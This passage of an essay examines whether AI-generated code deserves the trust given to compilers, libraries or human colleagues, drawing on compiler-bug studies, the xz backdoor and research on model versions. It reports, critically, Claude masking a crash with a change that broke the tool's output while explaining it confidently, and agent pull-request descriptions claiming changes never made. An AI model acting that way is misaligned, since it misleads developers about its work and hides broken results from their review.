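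"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes a three-year search that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, 202 of them in LLVM and 79 in its main rival, GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including several compilers used for safety-critical systems. Some mistakes were very basic. For example, the version of GCC shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux compiled one comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

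Yang and colleagues also compiled a million random programs from Csmith with ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC. GCC's rate of wrong code ranged from about 0.005% to 0.04% across versions, and LLVM's from 0.0002% to 7.5%. These figures don't apply to ordinary code, because Csmith combines features in ways that people rarely do. But the researchers warned that programmers who leave the well-tested paths, for example by writing operating-system code or choosing obscure compiler settings, can meet bugs "quite frequently".

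A long record justifies trust in compilers, but most of that record comes from ordinary programs. The second premise therefore holds for ordinary programs and is weaker for unusual ones.

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, has earned trust in another way, through a machine-checked proof that its optimisations preserve the meaning of the program. Testing with Csmith did find faults in it at first. Six were in the front end, which reads the source code and was not yet covered by the proof. Two others arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

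CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years, the equivalent of one processor running for six years. They found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011, and it was the only compiler they tested in which they found none.

Later experience fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed the problems found in CompCert. All were in the specifications or in the unproved code around the verified core, mostly in the last step, which prints the assembly instructions. The engineers behind a control system for nuclear plants use CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). To do this, they need to know what the proof covers, which is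 part of the contract, but they don't need to be able to follow the proof itself.

Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that hardly anyone uses a verified compiler. Eline thinks ordinary compilers deserve trust because, when someone reports a bug, the developers can find the faulty lines, repair them and add a test that shows if the bug comes back. Nobody can do this with a model's parameters. A provider can train a model to make a mistake less often, but it can't locate the fault in the parameters and show that it has gone.

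### When programmers misread the contract

Ignorance about compilers has sometimes caused harm. A well-known case concerns a safety check in programs that receive data from outside. Such a program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, from the address `buf` to `buf_end`. It must reject any message whose stated length, `len`, is too long for the buffer.

Many programmers wrote two checks. The first rejects a message if `buf + len >= buf_end`. The second rejects it if `buf + len < buf`, which looks impossible but can happen when the sum is too large for the machine to store and wraps around to a small number.

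Suppose a toy machine has 1,000 addresses, from 0 to 999. The buffer runs from 900 to 950, so it has room for 50 bytes, and an attacker sends a message with a length of 150. Adding that length to the buffer's starting address gives 1,050, which wraps around to 50. The message passes the first check because 50 is below the end of the buffer, 950, but the second check rejects it because 50 is also below the start, 900.

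However, the C standard leaves pointer overflow undefined, so it sets no limits on what a program may do after an address calculation runs past the end of memory. One reason is that machines with a different memory layout don't wrap around in this way. Compiler writers can therefore assume that overflow never happens, in which case adding a length to `buf` can never give a number smaller than `buf`. The second check is then always false, and the optimiser can delete it. The attacker's message then gets through, and the program writes 150 bytes into a space for 50.

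The language rules allow the deletion, so the compiler is working correctly. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) found similar checks in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. A safe version compares `len` with `buf_end - buf`. In the example, it compares 150 with 50 and rejects the message without overflow.

Wang and colleagues built a checker called STACK to find such code. It runs an optimiser on a program twice, allowing it to exploit undefined behaviour only on the second run, and reports any code that the optimiser can remove or simplify only on that run. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that the researchers found with STACK. In Kerberos, a widely used login system, all 11 reports were real bugs, and attackers could have exploited one of them remotely. STACK also reported such code in 3,471, or 40%, of the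 8,575 packages in the Debian operating system that contained C or C++ code. Some of that code will have been harmless, since programmers do write checks that have no effect.

These programmers didn't know what the C language guarantees, and learning more about how compilers work could easily have misled them. When Wang and colleagues tried a check of this kind on old versions of GCC, the versions from 2001 and 2006 kept it, while one from 2007 deleted it even at the lowest optimisation setting. Someone who had carefully studied the 2006 version would have concluded that the check was safe, and would have been wrong a year later. Knowing only that C leaves pointer overflow undefined would have been enough to avoid the check from the start.

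The contract is hard to learn, though. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the official C language from the C that programmers believe they are using, and reports that even experienced programmers confuse the two. For example, the developers of the Postgres database tried to catch an overflow in division by checking the result after dividing, which was too late. They had tested the dangerous case in 2006 and decided that it "seemed OK", probably because they used a 32-bit machine. On a 64-bit machine, the same query crashed the server. The researchers sent a simple fix, but the developers preferred their own, which again depended on undefined behaviour.

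A contract may also leave out something that matters. Code that handles secret keys should take the same time whatever the key is, because attackers can learn a key from small differences in timing. C gives programmers no way to require this, so an optimiser may make the timing depend on the key. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, says cryptographers long had to write such parts in assembly language instead. They needed to know that the contract didn't stop a compiler from changing the timing, but not why a particular compiler did so.

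### Determinism, predictability and preservation of meaning

The third premise is that models are like compilers in the respects that matter. Critics usually answer that compilers are deterministic and models aren't, but this conflates three properties that a code generator can have separately.

| Property | Definition | How a generator could lack only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input always gives the same output | It picks storage slots at random, but all its programs behave alike |
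| Predictability | A user can tell in advance, closely enough for their purpose, how the output will behave | It follows the rules of its language exactly, but they are so intricate that users keep guessing wrong |
| Preservation of meaning | The output does only what the input allows | It loses the same cent every time, and everybody knows it |

Determinism is the easiest of the three to give a model. With the temperature set to zero, the software always chooses the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The output can still change from one run to the next, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained the main reason in 2025.

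Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the program may then be different. The code a developer gets can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

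Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A small open model then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a popular program for running models. The slowdown affects everyone who shares the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

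The repeatable modes also had gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in four configurations. With one small model, three of the four gave identical results throughout. With another, all four showed differences in every type of test. Qin and colleagues then built their own system and proved that its results do not depend on how the server schedules its work. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons.

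So a fixed model can be deterministic when given an identical prompt. But as Qin and colleagues point out, a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong output. Under their system, a model that wrote the faulty bill-splitting function from the earlier example would write it every time it got the same prompt.

A Trail of Bits article gives an example in which models agreed with one another and still lost something in the translation. Three leading models of late 2025 translated a short C function into Python. The C function takes an integer n and returns n + 1. All three models wrote the same Python function, which also returns n + 1.

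The two functions differ when n is very large. On most machines, the largest value of an ordinary C integer is 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define what happens when you add one to it. The number might wrap around to a negative value, or the program might crash or do something else. Python's integers have no fixed limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648. If another part of the C program relied on the number wrapping around, that part would break with the Python version. None of the models' responses mentioned the difference.

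C allows any result when a signed integer overflows, so Python's answer is as legal as any other. By that standard, the models did no worse than the compilers that deleted the overflow checks. But the C standard requires an unsigned integer to wrap around to zero, so the same translation would be wrong for unsigned integers. Programmers can also look up in the standard which behaviour a compiler must keep. They have no such reference for a model, so they have to test the translation or read it.

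The example also shows that agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, which is why a majority vote worked well. In this example, however, three models from three companies left out the same thing.

### Whether determinism matters

Defenders of the comparison think the concern about determinism is misplaced. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that ordinary software is full of unpredictable timing. Schmidt adds that a database may run the same query differently from one day to the next, and that the Go language deliberately shuffles the order in which it lists items in a lookup table. According to Schmidt, developers really want predictability and stable failure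 modes. Even Das (2025), who has doubts about the comparison, accepts that compilers may vary their output as long as they preserve the meaning of the source code.

They are right that determinism isn't essential. But in each of these cases, a contract limits what can vary. A database can use any method that returns the rows the query specifies. Go's rules don't specify the order of the items, so a programmer who needs a particular order sorts them. No similar contract prevents a model's code from varying in ways that matter.

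The variation is only sometimes harmless. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked several models, at a temperature of zero, to write a priority queue (a structure that returns the most urgent item first) in Rust. In ten runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different versions, which differed in names, layout and comments and all passed the same 28 tests. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different versions in 50 runs, and only 31 of them compiled. This was a single task, but it shows that variation alone is a poor guide to quality, since somebody had to run the tests to learn whether the variation was harmless.

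A model can also be predictable on average but not in a particular case. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements. The model's success rate was close to 96% each time, but for ten of the requirements, the number of valid test cases changed between runs. A team could plan around the 96% success rate, but it would still have to find the invalid test cases.

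New model versions add to the difficulty because they can respond differently to the same prompt. Jacopin's prompt included tests that the model was supposed to keep in the file. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left them out, but 4.6 kept them. Compilers also change between versions, as the deleted overflow checks show. Unless the compiler has a bug, though, staying within the C standard protects a programmer from those changes, while a prompt offers no such protection.

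Schmidt expects these problems to fade, as they did with garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory that a program no longer needs. In 2008, companies paid consultants tens of thousands of euros to stop it from freezing their websites, and today hardly anyone thinks about it. Models have improved very quickly since Haldar's first essay, and they may well keep improving. But garbage collectors always had a clear contract, which was to free only memory that the program could no longer reach. The consultants were dealing with delays, whereas with a model the uncertainty is about what the program will do. A lower error rate reduces that uncertainty but doesn't provide the contract that models lack.

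### Why a prompt is not source code

A compiler can have a contract because its input has a defined meaning. That definition has gaps, but people know what they are. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose among several options. This is a lot to learn, but a patient programmer or a tool such as STACK can work through it.

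Nobody could write such a list for English. Trail of Bits points out that "add error handling to this function" could mean catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or logging errors. "Split the bill fairly" doesn't specify who pays the extra cent. Even a model that never made a mistake would have to choose among many programs that fit the request, and the developer might not notice the choice until much later.

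Prompts also leave out things that people take for granted. Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for copied code, crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a confident explanation. The tool stopped crashing, but it also stopped producing results. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the user's computer couldn't tell apart. People who ask for a crash to be fixed don't normally add that the program should still do its job. In this case the project's tests checked for that, and they failed after Claude's change.

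Because a prompt specifies so little, developers keep the code rather than the prompt. Das considers this the fundamental difference from compilers. When a compiled program has a bug, the programmer corrects the source code and compiles it again rather than editing the machine instructions. When a model's program has a bug, the developer or the model edits the generated code, which then becomes the starting point for the next change. The equivalent with a compiler would be to throw away the source code and maintain the machine instructions by hand.

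Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, reached a similar conclusion using the programmer Kevlin Henney's idea that every way of programming needs a "repository of determinism", a layer that states exactly what the software does. This was machine code in the early days of computing and source code later. Loukides argued that a prompt can't take over this role, because rewording it or updating the model may produce a completely different program, which someone then has to understand and debug from the beginning.

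This difference counts against the comparison, but it also makes a model easier to use safely than an equally unreliable compiler. Pike, in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), estimates that some large companies compile their software several million times a day, and concludes that a compiler must fail less than once in a billion times. At a success rate of 99.9%, three million runs would produce 3,000 faulty programs a day, and no one would be looking for them. A model's code, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes it. A team can check the code once and keep using it, so it can tolerate a far higher failure rate from a model than from a compiler.

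In *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, Tomassetti, who designs programming languages, is mainly concerned with how much work it takes to check a model's code. Twenty lines of prompt can produce five thousand lines of code, and the developer has to review all of it to find out whether it matches the request. When a traditional code generator makes a mistake, its owner can fix the generator and improve all its later output, but Tomassetti thinks developers will always have to supervise a model.

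### What would make the comparison hold

The comparison would be much better if developers gave models an input with a precise meaning and something checked that the output matched it. *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) proposes this. For a service that moves money between accounts, the programmer would state that no balance may ever become negative, even if several transfers happen at once. The model would supply a program and a proof that it meets this requirement, and software would check the proof. The model could then write a different program each time, and the differences would matter as little as a compiler's choice of storage slots.

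A service that refused every transfer would also keep all balances from going negative, so someone would still need to validate the specification. CompCert's history suggests the same caution, since its remaining faults were in the specifications and the unproved parts.

Tomassetti would give the model a smaller role. A person and a model would first write a short, exact description in a language designed for one subject, such as tax rules. The person would review that description, which serves as the source, and an ordinary deterministic compiler would translate it into code.

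Translation from one programming language to another comes closest to compiling, because the input is already a program. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. For the function that returns n + 1, a test with n = 2,147,483,647 would probably have exposed the difference, but someone would still have to decide which behaviour they wanted.

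Haldar also recommends detailed specifications, tests and feedback loops as the way to make models dependable. This is good advice, but it changes the argument, because developers who follow it are relying on their own checks. They don't normally test a compiler's machine code against a specification, because they trust that the compiler satisfies its contract.

A team can find out whether it relies on the model the way programmers rely on a compiler by asking whether it would delete all its generated code and regenerate it from the specification before the next release. Programmers routinely delete compiled programs and rebuild them from source. A team that wouldn't dare do this with its generated code is relying on that particular code and on whoever checked it.

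## What the comparison with libraries and human colleagues shows

Much of the code in a modern program comes from libraries, collections of code that other people have written for reuse. A developer who needs to compress a file or download a web page calls a library's functions and rarely reads the thousands of lines behind them. People who defend using a model's code unread often point this out. A library is a closer match for generated code than a compiler is, since libraries and generated code are both particular pieces of code that somebody could read but usually doesn't.

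### Why developers use code they have never read

A good library gives its users several reasons to rely on it. Its documentation serves as a contract specifying what each function takes and returns. Each release has a version number, and developers can keep using one release until they decide to switch. Many other programs run the same code, so someone has probably already found the common bugs. The library also has maintainers who answer questions and issue fixes. For the download tool curl, daniel.haxx.se's *curl 8.23.0* lists 281 bug fixes and 24 security fixes from 42 days of work, with 84 contributors.

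Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, argues that developers came to trust libraries too readily, "trusting more code with less justification for doing so." They once bought software from known companies, often with a support agreement. Free open-source projects later replaced much of it, and the big ones earned strong reputations. Then dependency managers, programs that download libraries automatically, made even tiny libraries worth publishing. In January 2019, the dependency manager NPM offered over 750,000 packages, and about 30% of them relied, directly or indirectly, on one that consisted of a single eight-line function.

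Cox recommends reading some of a library's code, running its tests, and looking up its security history and how quickly its maintainers fix bugs. Popularity isn't enough. When Cox and a colleague built a code search engine at Google in 2006, they first chose PCRE, a widely used library for matching text patterns. Google's security team told them about its history of memory faults, and in one simple test PCRE ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. The two of them eventually wrote their own library. But Cox admits doing only some of these checks on some libraries, and says the whole decision is usually "let's see what happens".

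Libraries also bring in other libraries. Tratt's *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes a program with 20 direct dependencies that pulled in 161 more, and a flaw in any of them is a flaw in the program. The argument from libraries therefore starts from the doubtful premise that developers are right to rely on libraries they haven't read. They do this all the time, but it justifies relying on generated code only where relying on the libraries was justified.

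### How the xz backdoor got through

In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz. Over the following months, several people, probably invented, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project, while Jia Tan kept sending useful work. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.

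In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in binary files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it was only in the release package that Linux distributions download, not in the public repository where people read the source. The code targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but several distributions had modified it to load a system library that did. On an affected server, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

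Users could not have detected the backdoor in xz from its documented interface, because xz still compressed files as documented. Documentation describes what a library does with its inputs, and users assume that the library does nothing else.

Locking a library to a fixed version protected everyone who hadn't upgraded, and Red Hat reports that the backdoor reached only a few leading-edge distributions. But locking did not protect anyone who had chosen the new version, because the official release contained the backdoor. Staying on an old version can also be dangerous. Cox recounts that in 2017 attackers stole the personal details of 148 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a library flaw, although a fix had been available for two months.

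Support from maintainers failed completely because the attacker, Jia Tan, was one of them. When a memory checker began reporting errors in xz on Red Hat's systems, Jia Tan published a fake fix and the next day replaced the malicious files with versions that no longer caused the errors.

One of the many people running xz eventually found the backdoor, about five weeks after the first malicious release. Nobody had found it by reading the source. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that logins had been using a lot of processor time, and that tracing this and a few other oddities had led to xz.

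### Generated code beside a library

| Reason to rely on the code | Established library | Newly generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Documented interface | Maintainers write it, and users report mistakes in it | The model can write it, but nobody else has tried it out |
| Fixed version | The code stays the same until the developer upgrades | The code stays the same until someone on the team edits it |
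| Many users | Thousands of programs may run the same code | Usually one program runs it |
| Maintainers | People outside the team find and fix faults | Only the developer who accepted it |

Generated code stays at a fixed version because no outsider can issue a new release of it. For small functions, this advantage may outweigh everything else. Cox quotes a proverb from the Go community, "A little copying is better than a little dependency." When a model writes an eight-line function, the developer can read all of it, and there is no outside maintainer for someone like Jia Tan to replace.

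Generated code's lack of users and maintainers matters much more when it replaces a larger library. A developer who replaced every library with generated code would be responsible for all of its bugs and security flaws, as Open Source Security (2025) points out. Stenberg (2026), who leads the curl project, describes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* how somebody used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust for a reported $8,600. In a little over three weeks, the agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In the same period, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, and the rewrite had none of those fixes.

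The rewrite has some advantages. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026 up to mid-November. The rewrite's owners could also convert each new change to curl as it appears, at about 11 a day, but they would then be relying on curl's maintainers again.

A model can often fix a bug within minutes once someone describes it, so one could call it a maintainer, and a more available one than a tired volunteer. Human maintainers are under strain. Stenberg closed curl's reward scheme for security reports after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). But thousands of strangers report a library's bugs, while a function with one user has only that user to notice them.

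AI has also made it harder to judge libraries by the signs Cox recommended. The programmer Simon Willison used to take a long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests as evidence that someone had taken care over a project. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) says an agent can now produce all of these in half an hour. He now gives more weight to whether somebody has used the software.

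### When a track record lapses

New code has no track record of its own, so a developer who hasn't checked it can only point to the model's. That record can go out of date quickly. A library version pinned today will work the same way for years, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), while providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release.

A newer model is usually better on average but may fail at things the old model did well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each pair, they looked at between 43 and 125 problems that the older model had solved, and the newer one failed between 10 and 17 of them. In one problem, n cars drive towards n cars coming the other way, and the program must return the number of collisions.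 Each car meets every oncoming car, so the answer is n². The older model got this right, but the newer one returned n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs among n cars, so for three cars each way it gave 3 instead of 9.

These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that ran without a reasoning stage. Today's leading models would solve nearly all of these problems, so the rates don't apply to them, but the warning about averages still does. A team can't tell from a higher average score whether a new model is still good at the team's own tasks.

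A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a test in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the model had started to put around its code, so it doesn't show that the code itself got worse. The new formatting would still have broken any software that ran the model's replies directly.

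A coding agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding agent. Anthropic first reduced the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Later, Anthropic told the model to keep its replies short. None of these changes altered the model itself, but a team that had measured the agent's performance in February would have expected too much of it in April.

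A model update doesn't affect code that a team has already accepted. But the old model's track record no longer applies, which matters when the team decides how closely to check the next change. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests an automatic gate that runs a fixed set of tests on each new model and blocks the switch if the results fall below a threshold.

### What millions of users test

Popular models have far more users than most libraries, so in a sense they are better tested. Users noticed the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic's own tests could reproduce it. The bug that deleted the model's reasoning had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's staff. Mass use is good at revealing that a tool has got worse or often fails at some common task.

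A model's wide use is much less informative about a particular function it generated. Suppose a fault shows up once in 100,000 calls. If programs call a library function ten million times a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, and somebody will probably report it. If a generated function has the same fault and one company calls it 200 times a day, the first failure will take 500 days on average. The model's millions of other users don't shorten that wait, because they are running different code.

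Those users do provide evidence about how likely the fault was. If a million developers asked for similar functions and 98% of the results were correct, the result of a typical new request has roughly a 2% chance of being wrong. But nobody can look this figure up, because developers who find mistakes in generated code usually fix them without reporting them, whereas users of a library report bugs to a public list. A library's maintainers can also fix a bug once for everyone who upgrades, but when a provider trains a mistake out of its next model, the mistake remains in the programs that the old model wrote.

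The evidence transfers best to routine code. Willison no longer reads every line when an agent writes a simple web service that runs a database query and returns the results, because the agent reliably gets this right. Models write code like this constantly and with little variation, so it is almost like a library function. A rule about how one company refunds partly used gift cards is different, since perhaps nobody has asked for it before.

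### Why developers trust colleagues

Developers also merge code from colleagues without knowing how their colleagues' brains produced it. As with doctors, reliance doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. But this doesn't show that a model's code deserves the same trust, because developers have other evidence about their colleagues.

Part of that evidence comes from a shared background. Reviewers know nothing about a colleague's neurons, but they have similar brains and probably similar training, so they can ask themselves what mistakes they would have made. This works less well for models, which make many of the mistakes people make but also fail at things people find easy.

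Colleagues also share an understanding of the project. According to a passage posted on Willison's blog in August 2026, people rarely write this understanding down in one place, and much of it comes from asking questions and having to explain changes to each other. An agent can read the code and documents faster than any person. But if the team agreed over lunch that old invoices must never change, and nobody wrote it down, the agent has no access to that decision.

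Reputation is another difference between human colleagues and agents. Willison compares agents with another team in a large company that provides an image-resizing service. Willison would read that team's documentation, try the service, and look at its code only if something went wrong, and now treats agents in much the same way. This makes Willison uneasy, because the human team would suffer professionally if it delivered rubbish and an agent would not. Willison also worries that each unchecked success makes it more tempting to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

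A reputation is evidence of past work and a reason to be careful in future. A model can have a track record, but it has no career to protect. Its provider can lose customers, and Anthropic reset all its subscribers' usage limits after the problems in spring 2026. But a provider will probably never hear about a faulty function in one company's payroll system. If that function underpays people, the developer who merged it will have to answer for it.

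The xz attack shows why having something to lose matters even among people. Jia Tan had done two years of good work, was cooperative, and could give plausible reasons for each change. But nobody knew who Jia Tan was, so whoever used the name could abandon it after the attack.

### Whether a model can explain its own code

Developers can also ask colleagues for their reasons, and models answer such questions readily. How much the answer is worth depends on the question. If the question is what a change does, developers can check the answer against the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 changes with agent-written descriptions and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. These figures are rough, because the automatic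 score used to find mismatches missed almost half of those in a sample that people had checked. When the researchers sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, the most common problem, at 45%, was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

A developer can also check a model's account of why the code is correct, such as why the shares of a bill add up to the total. The model's account of how it came to write the code is much harder to check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. On this view, the explanation is just more plausible text. That seemed to be the case when Anthropic's model described carrying the one.

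Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more value in such explanations. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other models then had to predict how the first model would answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

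(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation provided 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

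However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Nobody has shown that these results hold for code, where a single answer may run to hundreds of lines. A model's account of how it wrote a function is therefore some evidence, but weaker evidence than the agent's log.

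Explanations also get worse with time. A colleague may remember six months later why they chose an odd default value, but a new session with a model has only the code and whatever notes the team kept. Any careful reader could reconstruct the same explanation from those.

### Treating the model as a junior developer

The common advice to treat a model like a new junior developer is sensible as a rule about permissions. Teams give new people small tasks, explain the background, review their work and keep them away from the live database, and the same practices make sense for an agent.

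The advice is less useful for predicting mistakes. With a person, success at a hard task is good evidence about easier ones. Someone who can fix a subtle timing bug can almost certainly copy a list of country codes without dropping one. This inference is weaker for a model, which may do the hard task well and still get the easy one wrong. A reviewer who checks the hard parts closely and skims the easy ones, as they might for a junior colleague, may miss a mistake in the easy parts.

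The label also understates what current models can do. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change to Claude Code, along with all the related code, the model found the bug that the human reviewers had missed, which few people would expect of a junior developer. The previous version, Opus 4.6, did not find it.

Junior developers also learn from being corrected. A model's parameters don't change when someone rejects its patch, so it can make the same mistake the next day unless the team adds the correction to the instructions the agent reads each time. And people produce code at a pace others can follow. Willison describes going from 200 lines a day to 2,000, and a senior engineer who could comfortably supervise 200 may not be able to supervise 2,000.

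A team can reasonably trust a junior developer more over the years as they become senior, because they are the same person throughout. A team that relaxes its reviews after six good months with a model may later be using a different one. The team would then need to know how well the new model does each kind of work the team plans to stop checking.

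## When checking the code makes its origin irrelevant

A team that could check every program completely would not need to know whether its model had changed or how good the new one was. This is the best argument for ignoring the model, and people in a few fields already work this way.

### Why the origin can drop out

Whether a program meets its specification depends only on the program, the specification and the rules of the programming language. If a model and a person happen to write the same bill-splitting function, character for character, then either both versions split every bill correctly or neither does. Suppose that some evidence about the program, E, settles whether it is correct. Facts about the generator, G, then have nothing left to add:

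P(correct given E and G) = P(correct given E)

For example, suppose model A gets 95% of payroll functions right and model B only 40%. Before anyone checks a function, it matters a great deal which model wrote it. Now suppose the team accepts only functions that come with a valid proof, which no faulty function can have. Let a be the chance that a correct function from model B comes with one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted function from B is correct is

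(0.4 × a) / (0.4 × a + 0.6 × 0) = 1

The same calculation gives 1 for model A. Model B will waste more of the team's time because more of its attempts will fail, but the functions the team accepts from it are just as likely to be correct. This result depends on a faulty function having zero chance of passing. If that chance is above zero, the model's record affects how likely an accepted function is to be correct.

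Someone who called a function incorrect because a model wrote it, despite a proof that it is correct, would commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin when there is better evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by a fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it correctly predicted how many forms benzene's simple derivatives have, not because of the dream. In 1938 Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, or how someone arrives at a result, from the context of justification, or the reasons for accepting it.

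An appeal to origin isn't always a fallacy, though. If the only evidence for a claim is that somebody made it, the main way to judge it is by that person's reliability. Code that nobody has checked likewise has to be judged mainly by the reliability of the person or model that wrote it.

### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. It makes no difference whether the numbers came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. Similarly, finding a formal proof may take years, but a program can check that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules.

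The program that checks proofs can be very small. HOL Light, a system for writing machine-checked proofs, has a core of fewer than 500 lines, and every proof must pass through it. The core rejects any proof with a mistake in it, so the software that searches for proofs can be huge and buggy, or it can be a language model. A few experts can read 500 lines carefully, which nobody can do for a model's parameters.

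Necula (1997) applied this idea to programs from strangers in *Proof-Carrying Code*. One of the test cases was the packet filter, a small program that runs inside an operating system and picks out certain network messages. A faulty filter could overwrite the system's memory, so a computer that accepts filters from outside needs protection. The method has four steps:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the message, and write only to this block of memory".
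2. Whoever wrote the filter sends it along with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The computer works through the filter's instructions and derives a logical formula that guarantees, if true, that they obey the policy.
4. It checks that the proof really is a proof of that formula, and then runs the filter.

If somebody alters the filter in transit, the proof will usually no longer match, and the computer will reject the filter. If the proof still matches, the altered filter is also safe. The computer doesn't need a signature or any information about the author. In the xz attack, an authorised maintainer published the malicious release, so checking who had published it would not have helped. A proof would have helped only if the policy had ruled out what the backdoor did.

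A similar approach works for compilers. CompCert's developers proved most of their compiler correct for every program it might translate. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposes checking each run separately instead, by comparing the source program with the compiler's output. The compiler can then be unreliable, as long as the checker catches its mistakes. Lopes and colleagues (2021) built such a checker, Alive2, for LLVM's optimisations and found 47 new bugs by running it on LLVM's own tests. Alive2 follows loops only up to a limit, so it can miss faults that a full proof would rule out.

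Trying to prove code correct can reveal faults even when the code comes from an excellent source. In 2002 Tim Peters, a highly respected programmer, wrote a sorting method for Python that Java and Android later adopted, so it ran on billions of devices. In 2015 de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove the Java version correct. They failed because certain very large arrays made it crash, a fault that years of heavy use had not revealed.

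### Models that write their own proofs

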